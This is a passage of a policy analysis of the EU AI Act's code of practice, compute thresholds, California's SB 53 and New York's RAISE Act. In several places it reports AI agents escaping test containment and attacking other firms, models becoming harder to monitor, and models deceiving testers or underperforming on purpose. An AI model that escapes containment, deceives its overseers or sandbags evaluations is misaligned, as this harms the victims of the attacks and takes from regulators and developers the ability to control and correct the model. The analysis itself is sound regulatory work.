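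The code cannot settle this disagreement. Its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, the promise goes further than the Act requires. The Commission could publish its interpretation of the exemption, though the EU's Court of Justice could overrule it.

### The five-day report

Measure 9.3 fits the incidents well. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a "serious cybersecurity breach", which explicitly includes cyberattacks. It must also report if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model was involved. This duty applies throughout the model's life, so under the code's terms it covers a model in testing.

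The initial report must include the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

If a company had learned on 20 July that its agent had broken into another firm, its first report would have been due by 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, updates would have been due by 22 August and 19 September. If the company had resolved it by 31 July, the final report would have been due by 29 September. Either way, the AI Office would have had a fairly detailed account before October.

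The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. The companies may have sent no incident reports, or reports with little detail. The AI Office may also have wanted information that a report on one incident does not contain, such as whether similar incidents had happened before. Companies do not have to publish the incident reports they send to regulators, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either company met the deadline.

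The measure has some weaknesses. The five days begin only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring can delay a report. The chapter's glossary does not define a serious breach, and a company could argue that a short intrusion with little damage was not serious.

A more important gap concerns near misses. If an agent leaves its test environment but staff stop it before it reaches anyone, the company must consider the event in its own risk assessments, but Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for telling the AI Office. Such events could give the earliest warning that containment is failing. The Commission tried to collect this information afterwards by requesting all instances of breached containment. A revised measure could require companies to report every such breach, with a longer deadline if nobody was harmed.

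The existing text is adequate for the attacks themselves, but the Commission has not yet enforced it. OpenAI made its disclosure in July, before the Commission could impose fines. An incident that a company discovers now would be a fairer test of the measure.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This "chain of thought" can show people, or other software, that a model is planning something it should not do. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Those reports may turn out to be exaggerated, but the code relies on readable reasoning in several places:

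| Provision | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought after release | One example among many methods |
| Measure 3.5 | Giving independent evaluators access to chains of thought | Required if they are available, except for models that count as similarly safe or safer |
| Measure 5.1 | Filtering training data that could make written reasoning misleading | An example of a safeguard |
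| Measure 7.5 | Telling the AI Office if reasoning becomes less legible | An example of information that may be relevant |
| Appendix 3.4 | Giving testers access to chains of thought | "As appropriate" |

None of these provisions requires a model's reasoning to stay readable. If a company's next model reasoned in a form people could not follow, the company might have to tell the AI Office but could still release the model. Independent evaluators would receive either no reasoning or reasoning they could not interpret.

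The code's general duties offer some protection. Testers must minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation, and the company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessment. If the company could no longer read the model's reasoning, it should need stronger evidence from other sources before calling the risks acceptable, though it would decide how much stronger.

The code therefore provides for an early warning but sets no minimum standard. Simply requiring a readable chain of thought would be a poor remedy. Written reasoning does not always reflect what leads a model to its answer, and companies under pressure to produce reassuring text might train their models to write it. The rule would also tie the code to one way of building models and could soon become outdated.

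A standard for results would be better. Companies could stage examples of misbehaviour, such as an attempt to leave a test environment, and measure how many their monitoring catches. They would repeat the test for each new model and could use any monitoring method that worked. Models may learn to recognise staged examples, so this test would also need regular replacement.

### Enforcing the rules or changing them

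In a November letter, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain in calling for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk shifted dramatically in 2026 as the latest models gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They ask the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger steps where necessary, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI and to be able to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

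The Commission also considers its existing powers sufficient. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks, under threat of large fines or even bans. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. If it does not, even full enforcement would leave out the stage at which both incidents happened. Revising the code alone would not fix this, because the code cannot extend the Act's duties.

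The Commission could act on part of the problem without winning that argument. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents "involving the model or a similar model" among the grounds for updating a Model Report, which means repeating the full risk assessment. If the agent that escaped was closely related to a model already on the market, the company should have considered whether its case for the released model still held. This duty concerns a product on sale, so the research exemption should not matter.

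The same duty can apply to competitors. A signatory with a model similar to OpenAI's or Anthropic's should have considered what the incidents meant for its own risk assessment. The AI Office could ask all signatories whether they did so and what they concluded. This would spread the lessons further than a case against two companies, but it would not hold anyone responsible for the escapes. The code also requires updates only within "a reasonable amount of time".

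The evidence supports the letter's call to enforce the rules on incident reporting and risk assessment, because their current text is good enough to use. Enforcement alone would not set a standard for test environments or a minimum level of monitorability. The first review of the code, due in July 2027, could add both, but formal cases may not be finished by then, even if the Commission opens them in December or January. A company could then challenge any fine in court.

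The reviewers may therefore have to write rules on testing before anyone knows whether the Act covers it. They could reduce the legal risk by making containment a condition of release, because the Act clearly covers releases. To sell a model, a company would have to show in its Model Report how it had contained the model during testing, and list every containment failure. The rule would still not apply to a model that the company never put on the market.

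## The EU's computing-power threshold for the riskiest models

The EU code's safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk class. For most models, that depends on a computing-power threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The threshold has not changed in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the Act's final shape in December 2023, although France, Germany and one of the code's chairs have supported revising it.

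### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of operations, counted in FLOP, that go into training a model. During training, a computer feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it is made of. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. This gives a simple estimate:

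training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13), which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds to 4 × 10^25. That is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with about 111 billion parameters would just reach the threshold with the same data.

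The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Some models are split into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. If such a model had 600 billion parameters but used only 40 billion for each token, training it on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The model would fall below the threshold despite being larger than Llama.

A second method calculates the total from the hardware used. If a company ran 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 65 days and got 40% of that speed in practice, the total would again be about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends that companies report both estimates so that the AI Office can look into large differences.

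Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Recital 111 of the Act includes computation used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with a few defined exclusions. They warn that any definition encourages developers to choose designs whose counted computation stays under the limit.

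### Why 10^25

The threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which define the Act's systemic-risk class but are harder to measure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture those models. Training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it.

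*AI Agents Should be Regulated* calls the threshold arbitrary and without scientific grounding. No known danger begins at 10^25 operations, but the threshold separated the leading models of 2023 from the rest fairly well. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model that year in Epoch AI's data, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

The computing-power threshold is fixed, but the definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest training runs grew at that pace for three years after Gemini Ultra, the largest at the end of 2026 would use 320 to 625 times the threshold amount of compute.

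### How many models are over the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed published forecast, projecting the number of released models to the end of 2028. The table compares this forecast with Epoch AI's counts for April 2025.

| Threshold | Models over it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
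| 10^26 | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

They first project the total computing power available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They then assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models at least a tenth the size of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

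The growth rate of 4.1 times a year is a judgement. One source implied 3.4 and another 6.3, and Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight. The forecast also isn't a direct count of the models the Act covers. Some of the forecast models will be available only in China, and some may not count as general-purpose. On the other hand, Epoch AI's database leaves out less prominent models, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have duties too.

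The chairs' figure of 5 to 15 companies can be consistent with the forecast of 165 models, because one company can have many models. If 15 companies made all of them, each would have 11 on average. But Kumar and Manning expect more developers to reach the largest scale. That scale is also rising further above the threshold, so a company could soon cross the threshold with a model that nobody considers advanced.

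The chairs' assumption affects what the code can reasonably demand. Outside evaluators, reports every six months and protection against well-funded thieves are manageable for a large developer, but they could take up much of a small company's budget. The AI Office would struggle as well, because 165 models would mean between four and five for each of the 36 evaluation staff that Stan counted. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

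### Why compute predicts less than it did

Larger training runs generally produce better models. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. The link also holds, more weakly, for average scores across many tasks. But compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task, such as helping to make a weapon, which is a serious limitation for a safety rule.

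Better algorithms and data have further weakened the link between computing power and capability by letting developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. An EU official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons acknowledged this, saying the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B wrote 10 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 40 billion parameters. Training the small model would take 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold of 10^25. Generating the text would take another 8.1 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Recital 111 counts the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training computation, so the small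 model should be over the threshold, but only if its developer knows and reports how much computing went into the text. The recital does not mention the operations used to train the large model.

Finally, developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing power after training. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much computing power as when it writes 100, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU's threshold with others and finds that none bases duties on the computing power used to run a model. The paper lists using more computing power at this stage as one of four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities below a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model already trained.

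The threshold is therefore becoming outdated, because it covers more and more models that are well behind the best and misses small ones that can do what only the largest once could. No single new number can correct both problems. Erben and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while the regulator's limited capacity is a reason to raise it. Another reason to raise it is that society may learn to defend itself against a given capability.

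Whether to raise the threshold depends on what the class is for. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as they grow. But a model that can help make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. If defences have not improved, a threshold that rises with the most advanced models will exempt dangerous models from the class's duties simply because they are no longer new.

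### The tools for repair

The Act's drafters expected the number to date, and gave the Commission and companies several ways to adjust its effects:

| Tool | What it does | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Changes the number, or adds benchmarks | Consultation of national experts; no objection from Parliament or the Council | Drafting, then three months for objections, or six if extended |
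| Designation | Adds one model below the line | A Commission decision based on the criteria in Annex XIII | No deadline |
| Challenge by the company | Removes one model above the line | Well-supported arguments from the company | No deadline for the Commission's answer |
| Guidelines | Explain how to count compute | A Commission text, normally after consultation | A few months in 2025 |

Only a delegated act can change the threshold without new legislation. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This wording is firmer than the Act's wording on reviewing codes of practice, but the Commission still judges when a change is necessary. The same paragraph lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

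The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other capability tests
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
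- the number of registered end users

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these criteria to ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of its specialised inputs and outputs. Designation suits such cases, where a small model may have one dangerous ability. It would be slow for dozens of efficient models, since each needs its own decision and its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

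A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and what else affects its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, so a company that put off its safety work while waiting for an answer could have been breaking the law.

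This route would be more useful if the Commission published test scores below which it would normally accept a challenge. For now, companies have to guess what evidence is enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives them another argument. It interprets Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

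Guidelines are the quickest tool for keeping the rules current. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count compute and give 10^23 operations as a guide to which models are general-purpose. Guidelines cannot change the 10^25 threshold, because it is set in the Act itself.

### What the Commission has done

As of early December 2026, the Commission had studied the threshold for more than a year and did not appear to have proposed a new one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs, supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

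In October 2025 the JRC published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. In one, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in California's law, and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews would cover how many models the threshold captures, how capable recent models are and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Their recommendation is expert opinion and does not bind the Commission.

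By Epoch AI's counts, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut the number of models above it from about 30 to 2 in April 2025. On Kumar and Manning's central forecast, it would only halve the number at the end of 2028, from 165 to 81. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. The recommendation for regular reviews is therefore more important than the exact threshold.

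If reviews took place twice a year, however, and Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections to a delegated act, the next review would be due before the last change took effect. Erben and colleagues also suggest a formula, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule of this kind would consistently cover 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company could not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors trained and disclosed.

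An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). That order is questionable, because raising the threshold would leave more models to be judged by those criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass within months.

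By May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". In July, the Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act but did not change the threshold. The Scientific Panel is responsible for advising on classification, but the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting does not mention the threshold. If the Commission changed the threshold by delegated act in January 2027, the change could apply from about April, or from July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The first review of the code is also due in July, so the reviewers may not know until then which companies they are writing for.

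### A crude number or capability tests

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it can be applied before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Notice at that point is valuable after the incidents of 2026, because a regulator can use it to prepare its evaluators and ask how the company will contain the model during testing.

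Outsiders can also check how much compute a company used without seeing its code, for example from the size of its data centres or its cloud provider's records. Most small developers fall below the threshold because they cannot afford a large training run. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that regulators do not have to measure a model's compute again after every round of fine-tuning, whereas they might have to repeat a capability test.

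The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the Act's original principle of technological neutrality, under which duties depend on how people use a system. The threshold also favours companies that can afford to redesign their training to stay below it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but this would also cast suspicion on honest developers with better algorithms.

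Capability tests come closer than computing power to measuring what the Act is concerned with. One study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying factors behind most of the differences between models' scores. Regulators could use the resulting measure of general capability to see whether a model is close to the best. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed.

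But the measure can only be applied to a trained model, so it cannot give warning before training. Its benchmarks must be replaced as they become too easy, and a company that wants to keep its model out of the class has a reason to let it score badly. A measure of general capability could also overlook a specialised model like ESM3. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute limits, argues that tests should not be the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk, but compute has the same limitation, since it does not identify any particular risk.

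Some risks depend on neither. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another JRC study, considers harms such as bias that become systemic because very many people use a model. A company can only count a model's users after releasing it.

These weaknesses are a reason to use compute and tests at different stages. A compute threshold could determine which companies must notify the Commission before training, and capability tests could then determine which models carry the full duties. The threshold could stay fairly low, because crossing it would require little more than a notification and a set of tests. The Act already allows part of this, since a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. The AI Office would have to run some of the tests itself, using private tests it has commissioned, to prevent companies from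 holding back their models' scores. With so few staff, it could do that for only a limited number of models a year.

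## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. Each law sets duties and definitions, companies write their own safety measures, and a state agency advises lawmakers on what to change. The laws contain few technical measures, but their definitions and the companies' documents could still become outdated.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 that Gavin Newsom had signed it. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later.

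### California's published frameworks

SB 53 covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

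- the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards, and how the company checks them before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- the use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased models
- how the company will update the framework, and any events that trigger an update

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

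The law sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". If a company's test of dangerous biological knowledge became too easy, SB 53 would not require a better one, whereas the EU code requires state-of-the-art methods. But citing the old test as proof of safety could violate the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

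Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". The EU code has a similar yearly assessment, but SB 53 does not list what the review must cover. A company that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to publish anything.

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. A company could weaken a safeguard, explain that its competitors had done the same, and still meet this duty. The public would still see the whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, whereas the EU code requires at most a published summary.

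California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague commitment.

### The Department of Technology's advice

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider:

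- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether companies can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can check who is covered

The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as this fits the state law's purposes. SB 53 does not give the department a standing body of experts like the EU's Scientific Panel.

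The last three considerations favour computing power over capability tests, which can only be run on a finished model. The department is therefore more likely to recommend a new computing-power figure than a new kind of threshold, and a new figure could still miss small, efficient models.

Only the Legislature can act on the advice, because the definitions are part of the statute and SB 53 gives the department no power to change them by regulation. The Legislature does not have to vote on the recommendations or reply to them. In the act's findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

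New California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass. A recommendation made at the end of 2026 therefore could not change the law before January 2028, unless lawmakers used the faster procedure for urgent bills, which needs a two-thirds majority. By then, the largest training runs may have grown another four- to fivefold.

The department's task also leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident", which the events of 2026 tested most. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside California's disclosure rules. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims or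 $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The department could comment on these conditions, but the law does not require it to.

### New York's amended act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

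The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), closely follows California's. It has the same thresholds for compute and revenue, nearly the same list of subjects for the framework, a yearly review and 30 days to publish and justify material changes. The main differences are in what the state can do afterwards:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services for incidents; Department of Technology for definitions | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
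| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly advice to lawmakers | On three definitions, from 2027 | On any part of the act, from 2028 |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | To implement the act and add reporting or publication duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

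New York's rule-making power has limits, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as broad. Implementing rules cannot contradict the act, so the office cannot change the 10^26 figure. The office can add duties about information, such as what companies must report after an incident or whether they must send it their frameworks, but its power does not clearly extend to prescribing a safeguard or a test.

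Even so, the office could probably fix some problems that California would need a new statute to fix. For example, it could require companies to report every time a model leaves its test environment, even if nobody is hurt. A company might object that the legislature had already decided which incidents must be reported, but the office could answer that the act expressly allows additional reporting that helps safety and transparency.

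The large developers also pay the office's running costs, and the Department of Financial Services sets each developer's share. This funding may help the office avoid the staff shortages that have limited the EU's AI Office.

A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in May would go much further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by 1 July 2028 and review them every year. The office would update the standards where necessary to reflect new science, more advanced models, incidents or gaps in the rules. The standards would resemble the EU code, but with a shorter review cycle and changes that bind companies without new signatures. A companion bill from the New York State Senate (2026) deals with outside verification of compliance.

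In June, the bill on minimum standards was still in committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456*. If it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### The board that California rejected

California nearly gave an agency more power in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some fine-tuned versions of them. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the compute thresholds every year by regulation. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

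A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and three experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

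The agency would also have issued binding rules on audits and yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, again with the board's approval. It could therefore have updated SB 1047's scope and some of its technical content without new legislation.

The agency had only partial control over the bill's scope. It could set the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost condition was fixed in the statute, rose only with inflation, and could otherwise be changed only by the Legislature. Suppose 10^18 operations cost one dollar, so that training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost $50 million, and the model would fall outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold.

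Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that "adaptability is critical" and that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. He also wrote that a law focused on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not specifically object to the board or to the agency's power to update thresholds.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold and makes that threshold harder to update. SB 53 leaves technical methods to companies and imposes lighter duties, so a poorly chosen threshold does less damage, which makes his decision less inconsistent than it looks. But the law meets his demand for adaptability mainly by letting companies adapt their own rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar pattern across the states up to June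 2026, in which the strongest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations. The company's better algorithms make the model as capable as rival models trained with twice as much compute, and it can carry out serious cyberattacks.

Under SB 53, this model is not a frontier model. If the company has never trained a larger one, the law's safety duties do not apply to it. If it has, it must publish a framework for the larger model, but the framework need not cover this one. Employees responsible for assessing risks at such a company would still have some protection, because the law's whistleblower rules extend to catastrophic risks from smaller general-purpose models.

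The company could easily cross the threshold later, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training. If the company used another 2 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The company would then have to publish a report on the model's risks before or when it released the new version.

The result in New York will be the same from January 2027. The office's rule-making power would not help, because the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models. The office could recommend a lower threshold in its first yearly report, due in January 2028, but the legislature would have to pass it.

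SB 1047 would also have excluded the model at first. From 2027, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold with the board's agreement, for example to 5 × 10^25 operations. But at one dollar per 10^18 operations, the model would have cost only $90 million to train, so it would still have been excluded because it fell below the bill's cost threshold.

In the EU, the same model would be nine times over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Neither state has a similar power, and their agencies can only recommend a change that would affect every model of that size.

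### Whether an agency should set the threshold

Speed is the main argument for delegation. An agency can change a threshold without waiting for a legislative session, and its staff can follow AI research more closely than lawmakers who also handle schools, housing and budgets. SB 1047 would also have required the agency to reconsider the threshold every year.

Opponents of delegation can reply that elected lawmakers should set the threshold, because it decides which companies face legal duties and penalties. An agency can also use delegated power to weaken a law. Under SB 1047, the officials who appointed the board's members could have dismissed them at any time, which would have left the board open to political pressure. Companies also need notice of changes, because they plan large training runs well in advance.

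Delegating the power to update the number does not guarantee updates. The European Commission already has this power but has apparently not yet proposed a new number.

Limited delegation would meet most of these objections. The Legislature could let an agency adjust the threshold each year within a set range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^27 operations. The agency would have to publish its reasons, and each change would apply only to training runs that began at least six months later. Lawmakers would still decide whether to replace compute with another measure. The model in the example could then come under the law without a new bill, as long as the statute did not add a cost condition like SB 1047's.

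### How companies used their frameworks in the first year

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of how companies revised their frameworks in SB 53's first year. The evidence comes from individual cases, mostly involving OpenAI.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against deception and sabotage that this level required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI explained what it had meant.

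This dispute shows a weakness in the duty to justify changes. If OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, and the company should have published a revised framework with a justification. The company had no such duty if the explanation only clarified the original meaning. An outsider cannot easily tell which it did, and the company has an interest in calling any change a clarification. Only the Attorney General can take the question to court.

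The incidents of summer 2026 led to more substantial changes. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its agents escaped, and that Meta had disclosed a similar breakout. SB 53 did not prompt the rewriting, but it will require OpenAI to publish the new text and its reasons if the revision materially changes its framework. Companies that published a framework when SB 53 took effect must complete their first yearly review around the end of 2026, so there is still little evidence on whether these reviews lead to improvements.

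OpenAI also called in August for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not justify leaving the gap in incident reporting open. Most small companies would be exempt from any duty that applied only to large developers, because the revenue threshold is $500 million.

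### Federal override

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by passing a law that overrides, or "preempts", state rules. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Members of Congress put forward several proposals in 2026:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June | Draft Great American AI Act | Bars state laws on AI development for three years |
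| July | FRONTIER Act | Overrides some state safeguards, but fewer than the June draft |
| September | Senate draft on a duty of care for AI companies | Overrides state AI laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then reworked part of it as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the act would create a national system with published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way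 to report violations.

The September draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. In late November, Congress was still considering a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, whose European branch had criticised the EU code, wanted a single national rulebook instead.

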